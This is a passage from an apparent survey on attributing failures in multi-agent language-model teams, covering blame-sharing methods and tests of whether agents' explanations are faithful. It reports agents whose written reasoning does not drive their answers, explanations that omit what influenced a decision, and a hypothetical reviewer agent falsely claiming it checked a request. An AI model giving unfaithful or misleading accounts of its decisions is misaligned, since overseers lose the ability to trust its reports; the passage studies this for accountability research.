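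A language model has no obvious equivalent of the doctor's beliefs, but "knew" could mean several things. The simplest is that the information was in the model's input. An investigator with a full trace can check this, although text in the input may have had no effect on the output. The investigator could also give the model the same input again and ask how likely a bug is, but the question draws attention to bugs, so the answer may overstate what the reviewer knew at the time. A third option is to look for the information in the model's hidden states, as Zheng and colleagues did with their probes. That could show that the model encoded something about the error, but not that it could have used that information.

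Whether the reviewer should have known about the bug may be easier to determine. An investigator could give several comparable models the same input the reviewer had and count how many notice the bug. If nine in ten do, the reviewer should have noticed it too. The comparison would have to use models from the time of the failure, because newer models would raise the standard.

Chockler and Halpern think moral judgement has to consider an agent's intentions and the other actions it could have taken. Their formulas leave out both, so they don't claim that the formulas define moral blame.

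### When improving the team earns more blame

Agents usually act many times, and each action changes what the others can do next. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied how to divide blame in this setting. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the average score a team earns with given policies, with later rewards counting for less. The blame to divide is the gap between the best possible score and the actual one:

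Δ = *J*(best policies) − *J*(actual policies)

For any group of agents *S*, Δ_S is how much the score would rise if only those agents switched to the best policies available to them. In the missed-bug case, every group could have prevented the whole failure, so Δ_S = 1 for all of them. In the double-bug case, Δ_S is 0 for each coder alone and 1 for the pair.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five methods:

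- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for the gap it could have closed alone. In the two bug cases, this is the leave-one-out effect.
- **The Shapley value** works as before.
- **The Banzhaf index** resembles the Shapley value but gives every set of other agents the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.
- **Max-efficient rationality** hands out as much blame as it can without giving any group more than Δ_S.
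- **Average participation**, their own proposal, splits each group's Δ_S equally among the members who make a difference, then averages over all the groups.

| Method | Missed bug | Double bug | Total never exceeds Δ | Total always equals Δ | Improving never adds blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 each | 0 each | no | no | yes |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | yes | yes | no |
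| Banzhaf index | 1/4 each | 1/2 each | no | no | no |
| Max-efficient rationality | any split of 1 | 0 each | yes | no | no |
| Average participation | 1/3 each | 1/6 each | yes | weaker form | weaker form |

All five methods assign no blame to an agent that never makes a difference, and all except max-efficient rationality assign equal blame to equal agents. Only max-efficient rationality guarantees that no group bears more blame than it could have prevented.

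The last column of the table is performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent's blame not rise if it changes its policy and the team does at least as well, with every other agent's policy fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy this property together with efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

A two-agent game they use, adapted here to software, shows the conflict. Two coders face a broken program, and each can do nothing, apply a quick patch or make a full repair. A full repair by either is worth 2 points as long as nobody patches. If anybody patches, the program is worth 0.9 whatever else happens. If both do nothing, it is worth 0. In that case the gap from the best possible score is 2 points and the coders' positions are identical, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 1. If the first coder patches while the second does nothing, the gap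 shrinks to 1.1. But the second coder can no longer make any difference, so the dummy axiom assigns it 0 and efficiency assigns the full 1.1 to the first coder, whose blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though the patch improved the result.

The higher figure has some justification, because the patch took away the second coder's chance to repair the program. As a training signal, however, it would be harmful, because the first coder would learn to do nothing. The axiom to give up therefore depends on whether the shares are used for compensation, where they must add up to the loss, or for training, where the rule must never penalize an improvement.

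The conflict also appeared in a simulation. One agent steered a character across a grid, and a second could override its moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent played best when it had an accurate model of the first. Marginal contribution and average participation gave it the least blame at that point, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider cases where investigators don't know the agents' policies exactly. They propose that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, a property they call Blackstone consistency after the jurist who would rather let ten guilty people go free than have one innocent person suffer. Their procedure calculates each agent's blame under every policy consistent with the evidence and keeps the lowest figure. In their tests, it never blamed any agent too much, whereas using a single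 best estimate typically did. But the total blame shrank as uncertainty grew, so poor performance can go unpunished. In a four-agent simulation, the calculation took about 92 seconds instead of 2. All these tests used small artificial environments where a computer could find the best policies, and nobody can do that for a team of language models.

### Who stands in for a removed agent

In the calculations above, an agent that made no mistake "acted correctly", but in a real team someone has to decide what that means. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the trace up to the removed agent's first turn, then replacing its messages with empty ones or with those of a fixed reference model. Their paper contains no experiments. They use the Shapley value only to share credit for successful runs, and for failures they look for the first error.

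The choice of replacements can change the result completely. Suppose the coder's replacement always writes a correct program. These are the Shapley values for the missed bug with three different replacements for the reviewers.

| What replaces a reviewer | Coder | Each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One who catches every bug | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One who misses half of all bugs | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Nobody, and the program ships anyway | 1 | 0 |

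In the middle row, the coder's bug ships with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 1 when none, one or both of the actual reviewers are at work. The coder is equally likely to come first, second or third in the order, so its share is the average, (0.25 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.58. In the bottom row, the reviewers get no blame because the bug would also have shipped with no reviewer. If the firm's software blocks any release without two approvals, removing a reviewer stops the release, and each share is again a third.

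Choosing a replacement therefore means choosing a standard of care, which the trace doesn't contain. A causal share also doesn't show whether an agent followed the rules. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a crash at a junction. One driver ran a stop sign but could have done nothing else to avoid the collision. The other kept to the speed limit but would probably have avoided the collision by speeding. A method based only on outcomes puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. For this reason, Triantafyllou and colleagues present their methods as a complement to rule-based judgements. An agent's causal share also doesn't determine which people or companies have a duty to answer for the agent.

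Even with an agreed replacement, the calculation takes a lot of compute because a team of *n* agents has 2ⁿ subsets. That is 8 for the three agents in the missed bug, 32 for Magentic-One's five agents and more than a million for 20 agents. Averaging over a random sample of orders reduces the work but adds sampling error.

Language models' choices are partly random, so estimating Shapley values requires repeated runs of each subset of agents. If each of the eight subsets of a three-agent team fails about half the time, running each one five times gives a Shapley value with a standard error of about 0.17, half of a one-third share. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take around 450 runs in total.

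### Reading contributions from a single trace

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, July 2026) presents a method that avoids the reruns by using only the recorded run. It starts from a scoring rubric for the final output. For each item that earned or lost points, a language model traces the content back through the messages and records which agents introduced it, passed it on or derived it from something else.

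The method uses this map to find the smallest sets of agents whose work is enough to support each item. If agents B and E are enough, the method removes the longer route through B, C and E as redundant, so C gets no credit for merely rephrasing B's evidence.

The method next writes the support for each item as an algebraic expression and divides every term equally among the agents in it. In the double bug, the crash needs A or B, which is *A* + *B* − *AB* when each letter is 1 or 0. Coder A gets all of *A* and half of −*AB*, so its share is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For the missed bug, the expression is the product of all three agents' mistakes, so each gets 1/3. These shares are the ordinary Shapley values, and Jiang and colleagues prove that the method always produces Shapley values under certain conditions, including that the value of a group of agents does not depend on the order in which they act.

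The test of the match used 50 medical questions from HealthBench and three agents that worked on separate parts of each answer. This design satisfied the conditions of the proof. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| Method | Kendall's tau with exact Shapley values | Attribution error | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
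| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Asking a model to judge the whole run | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

The method used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation because it needed one run instead of seven. The exact calculation requires a run for each non-empty subset of the three agents, so the saving grows with the number of agents. The accuracy is promising, but the main analysis left out rubric items on which the scoring model gave inconsistent scores, and the contributions of agents that work independently are the easiest to separate.

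The errors are more worrying for blame than for credit. The method sometimes missed cases where either of two agents alone would have been enough, as in the double bug. It also got the direction wrong for rubric items that deduct points, and it divided penalties unevenly when several agents jointly broke a requirement.

Tracing a bug's text back through the messages might also miss omissions. A reviewer who overlooks the bug writes nothing about it, so the trace might lead only to the coder. In a second experiment, on four more complex workflows, Jiang and colleagues compared their shares with how far the score fell when they inserted false information into each agent's work. The two rankings usually agreed, with an average correlation of 0.868 for moderate and severe errors. The exceptions included agents that contributed little content but could make the whole system fail when attacked.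 A reviewer that only answers yes or no could easily be one of these agents.

### Which agent to improve first

A developer may care less about which agent caused past failures than about which one to work on next. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IF-MAP* that these are different questions, because an agent may cause many failures and still be hard to improve. All three agents have equal shares of the blame for the missed bug, but rewriting a reviewer's instructions might help much more than rewriting the coder's.

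Their method, from October 2026, makes up to ten changes to one agent's prompt and runs the whole team with each version. It records how much the team's error rate changes and represents each prompt change as a direction in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then fits a simple linear model:

*y* ≈ *g* · *u*

Here *u* is the direction of the change, *y* is the change in error per unit of distance, and *g* is the estimated slope. The length of *g* is the agent's priority score. A long *g* means the team's results are sensitive to this agent's instructions.

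Mao and colleagues tested the scores on six workflows for coding, mathematics and question answering. Optimising the top-ranked agent's prompt raised performance by an average of 3.81 percentage points, compared with 1.85 for an agent picked at random. Giving the top-ranked agent a stronger model raised performance by 7.62 to 16.42 points, depending on the model, compared with 3.81 to 8.62 for a random agent. Optimising one agent's prompt instead of every agent's also reduced the tokens used by the small model that ran the workflows by 74.2%, even with the test runs included.

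Failure attribution worked better for choosing which agent to change than Mao and colleagues' argument might suggest. Choosing with FAMAS gave an average gain of 3.30 points, only about half a point less than choosing with the priority score, and did slightly better on one of the two coding workflows. The all-at-once method from Who&When gave 2.72 points. The priority score can also mislead when an agent's instructions are already very good. Every change then makes the team worse, and the slope is steep, so the linear model predicts that a change in the opposite direction would help, although no such improvement may exist.

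### Attribution for more than a million agents

*Leave-one-out* and sampled Shapley values have reached about a thousand agents in published work. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), from May 2026, extends the approach to 1.67 million with the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that vary continuously. Instead of adding agents one at a time, it turns them all up together from zero to full strength and adds up each agent's effect along the way:

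*φ*ᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)(*τ*, …, *τ*) d*τ*

This formula applies to agents whose strengths *x*ᵢ run from 0 to 1, where *f* is the outcome. For the bugs, let *x*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* makes its mistake and *f* the probability that the program fails. In the missed bug, *f* is the product of the three probabilities. Its slope for each agent is *τ*², and the integral of *τ*² is 1/3. In the double bug, *f* = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂), the slope is 1 − *τ*, and the integral is 1/2. Both results match the Shapley value, and the calculation doesn't require going through subsets of agents.

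The paper applies the method to two weeks of public activity on the social network Bluesky in April 2026. The formula for how much attention a topic attracts uses each user's reach, post count and reply count. The calculation takes less than ten milliseconds, three to five orders of magnitude faster than estimating Shapley values by sampling. On one technology topic, the tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24% of the attention. In a sample of 100 drawn from the most visible users, the same tier accounted for 48%.

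The paper concludes that small simulations can give the wrong answer about which kinds of agent drive a phenomenon. But much of the difference must come from the biased sample, since a group picked for its visibility already contains more prominent users. Random samples of 100 didn't inflate the top users' share, and they generally gave the top 1% less than its share in the full data. The paper also proves that a single correction factor is certain to reconcile small-scale and full-scale results only when the outcome is a simple sum over agents.

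The method is fast because it uses a smooth formula for the outcome. For a coding team, nobody has a formula that turns the agents' messages into a probability of failure, and estimating one would require the reruns that the method avoids. The main study also covers Bluesky accounts rather than language-model agents, although the method agreed with sampled Shapley rankings in three language-model simulations small enough to check. According to the paper, a large share does not mean that the outcome would have been different without that agent. An account with many followers can receive a share even for a topic it never posted about.

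## Project Ariadne and other tests of whether an agent's explanation is true

Dividing the blame among agents doesn't show why any of them acted as it did. An investigator can ask the agents for their reasons, or read the reasoning that many of them write down before they act. Either way, the explanation comes from the same language model that made the decision, and the investigator still has to find out whether it is true.

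### Convincing, faithful and useful

Suppose the late-fee firm asks its reviewer why it approved the program, and the reviewer replies, "Every test passed."

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with a human-written one. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that the result depends on who rates the explanation. A medical explanation that satisfies a patient may contain an error that a doctor would spot. People also explain the same decision in different ways, so a mismatch with one person's explanation proves little.

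The reply is faithful only if the reviewer approved the program because the tests passed. If the reviewer would have approved a program with failing tests because the coder called it urgent, the reply is unfaithful, however convincing it sounds.

An explanation can also be useful if it helps someone predict what the agent will do or decide what to do about it. From this reply, the firm could predict that the reviewer will reject programs that fail a test. An explanation can be useful or faithful without being both. For example, a complete printout of the numbers inside the model would be faithful, but nobody at the firm could use it.

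Two of the tests described below are meant to measure faithfulness, one by changing the agent's written reasoning and the other by changing its input. A third measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict the agent's behaviour. None of the tests measures plausibility.

### Planting a false step in the reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tested whether an agent's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. For each question, the agent, built on GPT-4o, wrote a series of steps and then an answer, *a*.

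1. A model rewrote one of the steps so that it contradicted the original.
2. The rewritten step replaced the original, and the agent continued from there, writing new steps and a new answer, *a*\*.
3. A different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored how similar the two answers were in meaning, from 0 to 1.

If *S* is that similarity, the faithfulness score is

*φ* = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

An answer that stays the same scores 0, which Khanzadeh takes to mean that the written reasoning made no difference to it. A trial counts as a violation if the similarity is above a threshold and the change to the step was strong enough that the answer should have changed. The paper gives no value for either threshold. It describes four ways of contradicting a step, such as reversing a fact or swapping cause and effect, but the experiment used only one, a flip in the logic of the first step.

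| Subject of the questions | Mean similarity | Mean faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 0.329 | 20% |

In one run about global warming, the planted first step was a claim that humans are not changing the climate. The agent's final answer was still almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.9698 and therefore a faithfulness score of 0.03. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the model already has its answer, and that the steps are "reasoning theater".

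The experiment doesn't establish that the written reasoning is theatre. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the planted contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. In those runs the reasoning may have worked as it should, since the agent rejected the false statement in writing and answered accordingly. A run in which the later steps accept the false premise and the answer contradicts them would be clear evidence of theatre, but the paper doesn't count such runs separately.

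An agent may also have two reasons for an answer, each sufficient on its own. Reversing one leaves the other in place, so the answer stays the same and the score is near 0 even if both reasons mattered. Leave-one-out fails on the double bug in the same way.

The experiment also had no placebo like ReplayRCA's, so some of the apparent faithfulness in mathematics could be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same problem.

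The size of the experiment is also unclear. The paper mentions 500 questions when describing the set-up, but its conclusion refers to 30 audits with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. Thirty audits are too few to produce the rates in the table, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 audits and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of 35.

Khanzadeh suggests using the score as a reward in training. This could harm a team of agents, because an agent would earn the highest reward by following a false premise to a false conclusion. A coding agent trained this way would be less likely to question a specification that contradicts the customer's request.

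### Whether the explanation mentions what changed the decision

Researchers can also change the agent's input instead of its reasoning and check whether the agent's explanation mentions the change. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* with a metric called Phi-CCT, which they credit to a 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues.

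In one example, the researchers give a model a text in which Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Since nothing else changed, a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

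For each trial, let *I* = 1 if the insertion changed the decision and *M* = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two over many trials:

Phi-CCT = Corr(*I*, *M*)

It is 1 if the explanations mention exactly those insertions that changed a decision, and 0 if mentions have no relation to influence.

The same test could show whether an agent discloses another agent's influence. Suppose the late-fee reviewer judges 100 programs twice, once without the coder's test report and once with it.

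| | Explanation mentions the report | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Report changed the verdict | 30 | 10 |
| Report didn't change the verdict | 20 | 40 |

For a table of this kind, the correlation is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

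The reviewer mentions 75% of the reports that changed its verdict and 33% of those that didn't. Some older tests count only the first figure. A reviewer that mentioned every report would score 100% on those tests, even though its explanations would not show which reports changed its verdict. Cheah and colleagues assign that strategy a correlation of zero.

Phi-CCT also depends on how often the reports change the verdict. If they changed only a tenth of verdicts, and the reviewer mentioned them at the same two rates as before, the reviewer's score would fall from 0.41 to 0.26. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if reports influence them about equally often. Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the insertions changed the decision, mainly to stop a model from scoring well in training by never mentioning anything.

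This idea has been used to train two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, by rewarding explanations that mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence. When the insertions were single words, Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

Other insertions were opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, and these are more like a message from a colleague. The untrained models rarely reported that the opinions had influenced them. The paper gives scores of 0.664 and 0.607 after training, but it gives the same two scores for a different test, in which the models only had to predict whether the opinion changed their decision. At least one of the pairs may be a reporting error.

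Both tests matter because a model can pass one and fail the other. Models trained to predict whether an inserted word had changed their decision became fairly good at it, but when asked to explain a decision, they often wrote that the word had no effect. Models therefore seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it.

These scores measure whether an explanation mentions the inserted word, not whether it fully accounts for the decision. The researchers searched each explanation for forms of the word, so they missed paraphrases and would have counted an explanation that named the word only to deny its influence. During training, they also labeled the word's influence using decisions the models had made before training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the models' decisions shifting toward those old labels.

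### Whether the explanation helps someone predict the agent

The most favourable evidence about self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They argue that many older tests, which try to mislead a model with a hidden cue, are losing their value because newer models increasingly resist such cues. Their own test is based on the idea that a faithful explanation reveals the model's criteria, and so should help an observer predict what the model will decide in similar cases.

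A model first classifies a case, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, followed by a real case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is

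NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it. If someone could predict the late-fee reviewer's verdicts 70% of the time without its explanations and 79% of the time with them, NSG would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The explanations would have removed 30% of the prediction errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with NSG between 11% and 37%. This doesn't contradict Khanzadeh's result, because an agent's account of the criteria it used could be informative even if its answer doesn't depend on each step it writes.

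A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues tested how much of this gain comes from self-knowledge. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage is statistically clear but small, since the other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. Another model could therefore supply most of what NSG measures by guessing at the reasons, and only the remainder is evidence that a model knows something about itself.

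The averages also include some bad failures. For 5% to 15% of a model's explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

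Usefulness varied by subject too. Averaged over the models, NSG was 43% on diabetes cases and only 6% on moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues note that an average gives too little assurance where a single failure could be serious. Investigators face this problem because the explanation of the one decision they are examining might be misleading. The study also used models rather than people as predictors, and its tasks were two-way classifications that gave the explaining models no obvious incentive to hide their reasons.

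### When the method of measurement creates the gap

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had four agents play poker against one another and checked whether each agent's move matched the decision it had stated. When a program identified the stated decision by searching the agent's text for phrases such as "should raise", the decision and the move differed in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8% when the program instead read a line on which the agent had to state its decision in a fixed format.

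The measured gap was therefore about 38 times smaller for Haiku and 12 times smaller for Gemini. Much of the original gap came from the phrase search, which often picked up a move the agent had considered and rejected. The search also found a decision in only 51% of Haiku's responses and 76% of Gemini's, compared with at least 95% for the fixed line, so the two methods covered partly different decisions.

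The low figures show that agents carry out the decisions they state, but not that their earlier reasoning led to those decisions. Each agent wrote its decision line just before its move, so it only had to repeat itself to be consistent.

Wang tested that link separately by having agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify staying in, the rule they were applying and their decision. In one hand, Haiku gave a 42% chance of winning and a minimum of 16.7%. Its stated rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the minimum by more than five points, but it only called, describing the hand as marginal.

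Haiku broke its own rule in this way in 11% of its decisions, almost always by playing too cautiously. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3%. In a further run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

An auditor could use the same check without access to the model's internals. If the late-fee reviewer had to record its rule, its evidence and its verdict on separate lines, a program could flag every approval that broke the rule. But when an approval complied with the rule, the check wouldn't show whether the reviewer had used the rule or reached its verdict some other way.

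Herrewijnen and colleagues object more broadly that existing faithfulness tests do not suit the explanations language models give of themselves. The tests mostly measure whether changing an input changes the output. However, a language model can give different answers to the same input by chance, and a missing comma may be enough to change its answer. It may also answer from memory after researchers have removed the relevant words, or refuse to answer because the edited text looks unnatural.

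Some of these objections apply to the tests above. Memory is an obvious problem when Khanzadeh reverses a well-known fact. In a Phi-CCT test, an inserted word may change the decision only because any edit to that sentence would. Researchers could deal with much of this by repeating each trial, adding a neutral insertion of similar length as a placebo, and counting only the difference.

Mayne and colleagues used real cases to avoid unnatural edits, and checked how much randomness mattered. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%. The explanations reached 36%, so chance variation explains less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score. Herrewijnen and colleagues' opinion piece, which reports no experiments, does not discuss tests of prediction.

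They also say that a model has no access to the processes that produce its outputs, which makes real introspection unlikely. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations is some evidence against this. It appeared even in the Gemma 3 family, whose models write no reasoning before they answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to measure whether explanations help people make better decisions, which they call actionability. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs the kind of faithfulness test they find lacking. The proposal works best for claims that people can check. If the late-fee reviewer reports that every test passed, the firm can check the test results in the trace, regardless of what happened inside the model.

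### From one agent's explanation to a team's

The tests by Khanzadeh, Cheah and colleagues, and Mayne and colleagues examined one model at a time, and Wang's poker players were rivals rather than a team. Of the metrics above, Phi-CCT would be the easiest to apply to a team, because another agent's message is an input that researchers can remove.

Phi-CCT would have the double-bug problem when messages overlap. If two testers send the late-fee reviewer the same favourable report, removing either report alone changes nothing, so Phi-CCT counts both as having no influence and lowers the reviewer's score for mentioning them.

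Raza and colleagues suggest adapting LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining a model's output by its inputs, by treating a signal from another agent as an input. Their review gives no worked example, but a simple case shows what SHAP could add. Suppose the reviewer agent receives a test report and a note from the coder saying that the program is urgent. The firm runs the reviewer many times with each combination of the two messages.

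| What the reviewer receives | Share of programs approved |
|---|---|
| Neither message | 20% |
| Urgent note only | 30% |
| Test report only | 80% |
| Both messages | 90% |

SHAP divides the rise from 20% to 90% between the messages by averaging each one's effect over both orders in which they can be added, as the Shapley value does for agents. The report gets 60 percentage points and the note gets 10. The firm can compare this split with the reviewer's own explanation. "Every test passed" would be a reasonable summary of these results, but it would be misleading if the note had received the 60 points.

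The method is less reliable when one message depends on another. If the reviewer also receives the specification, SHAP has to test the reviewer with the report but without the specification. This would never happen in practice, because the coder wrote the program and its tests from the specification, so the result may say little about the reviewer's normal behaviour. Shared memory causes a different problem, which Raza and colleagues mention as a limit on both methods. If the coder's note is also in a memory that the reviewer can read, deleting the message doesn't remove the information.

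They also suggest an "explainer" agent that turns the team's logs into a readable account. This agent would have had no part in the decisions, so the firm would have to check its account against the log. But the experiment with swapped explanations suggests that an outsider's account can be almost as useful for prediction as one from the agent that made the decision, at least for simple classifications.

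### MACIE's explanations of a whole group

In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) proposes a system that explains what a group of agents achieved together. It replaces agents with ones that act at random, measures how the group's score changes, and uses Shapley values to divide the result among the agents. It then fills in sentence templates with each agent's percentage contribution and the times of its most important actions.

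The agents in the tests were simple programs rather than language models, and they mostly took whichever action looked best at that moment. The tests covered 90 episodes in all across four small simulations, including one of traffic lights and one of a hunt, with two or three agents in each simulation. Random replacements also set a very low standard of care, since a careless reviewer would get credit for doing better than random choice.

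MACIE also calculates a synergy index, intended to show whether the group did more than its members could separately:

*SI* = [*Y*(all) − Σᵢ *Y*(*i*)] / max[*Y*(all), Σᵢ *Y*(*i*)]

Here *Y*(all) is the group's score, and *Y*(*i*) is the score when agent *i* acts normally and the rest act at random. Weinberg treats an index above 0.1 as a sign that the agents achieve more together than their individual contributions add up to.

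Three agents in a navigation task did worse than an entirely random group would have. They had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and they scored −73.4, where a lower score means more penalties. Their contributions, measured as Shapley values, were all negative and added up to −26.5. Shapley values add up to the difference between the real group's score and that of an entirely random group, so a random group would have scored about −47.

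Yet their synergy index was +0.461. Weinberg describes the group as 46% better than the sum of its individual contributions and sees "substantial emergent intelligence" in it.

The index doesn't support that reading. With negative scores, the formula as printed gives a positive index only when the group did *worse* than the sum. If the calculation used absolute values, it still compared the group's score with the total penalties from three separate runs, and almost any group would look good against that total.

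When the index is high, MACIE reports, "Positive emergence detected: collective performance exceeds the sum of individual contributions." A manager who read this would have no reason to suspect that three agents acting at random would have done better. MACIE generated the explanation from a fixed sentence, without a language model, but the index didn't measure what the sentence described. A calculated explanation therefore still needs to be tested for truth, as an agent's own account does.

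### Whether explanations help people assign responsibility

None of the experiments above asked people to use an explanation to decide who was responsible for a failure. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. A persuasive explanation from the agent at fault could similarly mislead an investigator.

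Researchers could test this directly by taking failures whose causes they know from counterfactual replay and giving the same trace to several groups of people. One group would get no explanation from the agents, another a faithful one, and a third a plausible but false one. Everyone would then say which agent was at fault and which person or company should answer for it.

In the late-fee case, the false explanation might be the reviewer's claim that it compared the program with the customer's request. The trace would show that it never opened the request, and the researchers could count how many people checked.

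## A planner, executor and critic pipeline, and the records that attribution needs

The trace can show that the reviewer's claim is false only if it lists the files the reviewer opened. Every attribution method depends on what the designers chose to record before anything went wrong. For some systems it is enough to save each of the three agents' answers, but most need a much more detailed record.

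### Blame from three saved answers

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) presents a pipeline in which three agents answer the same multiple-choice question in turn. The planner proposes an answer, the executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and the critic reviews both answers and gives the final one. The agents hand over their answers in a fixed format, and the system saves each answer.

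Comparing the saved answers with the correct one shows where an error started and what happened to it. An agent *repairs* an error if it receives a wrong answer and gives the right one, and does *harm* if it receives the right answer and gives a wrong one. If the final answer is wrong, a simple rule assigns the blame:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |
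| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |

The rule needs no judge model or reruns, but it doesn't test what caused the failure. When all three agents are wrong, it attributes the failure to the planner, even if the other two would have got the question wrong on their own. This probably happens often when one model plays all three roles. Barrak concludes that most unrepaired failures began with the planner, but the rule is biased towards that result.

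The experiment used 673 questions and eight ways of assigning GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the roles. These are the planners' error rates on the three benchmarks:

| Model as planner | AGIEval (exam questions) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

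As executor, Claude had a repair rate of 10.0%, compared with 2.3% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Gemini. As critic, GPT-4o had the highest repair rate (5.2%) and Claude had the highest harm rate (1.9%). Barrak presents these rates as totals over all the experiments, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions only on AGIEval, where Claude's 10.0% as executor is 79 repairs in 789 questions.

Those 789 questions include the ones the planner had already answered correctly, which needed no repair. The planners' error rates imply that Claude received about 161 wrong answers and repaired half of them. Gemini repaired 14% of about 74, and GPT-4o repaired 8% of about 142. Claude still has the highest repair rate, but Gemini moves from last place to second. A repair rate should therefore use only the planner's wrong answers as its denominator.

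Barrak credits the structured handoff with large gains in accuracy. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on PythonIO rose from 61.4% in a simple pipeline to 97.6% in the structured one. But Claude's answers as planner, before any handoff, were already about 96% correct, compared with 53.5% when it answered the same questions alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the handoff, perhaps the planner's prompt or the answer format. On LogiQA, where Claude did no better as planner than alone, the structured pipeline never gained more than 3.8 points.

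The combination that Barrak recommends, with Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, did no better than Gemini alone on any of the three benchmarks. The pipeline is more useful for showing what simple records can do when every message is a complete answer that someone can grade.

The firm had no correct specification to compare with the one the late-fee planner wrote. Barrak suggests substitutes for a correct answer, such as unit tests, but the late-fee program passed its tests because they came from the same faulty specification. To find the error, an investigator has to compare the planner's specification with what the customer asked for.

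### Telling the origin from the symptom

Many logs would not allow that comparison. They might record that the planner sent a message, the coder saved a file and the reviewer approved it, but not the contents of the message, file or review. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how much a language model can diagnose from such a log.

A program generated the benchmark's 312 traces. Each describes a workflow that has to update one specific record, such as a customer's order. In 216 of them, one of nine components picks a reference that is valid but belongs to the wrong record. No error is visible until a later component looks up the reference. The update then succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. These faulty traces form 108 pairs, and the two traces in a pair differ only in where the wrong reference entered.

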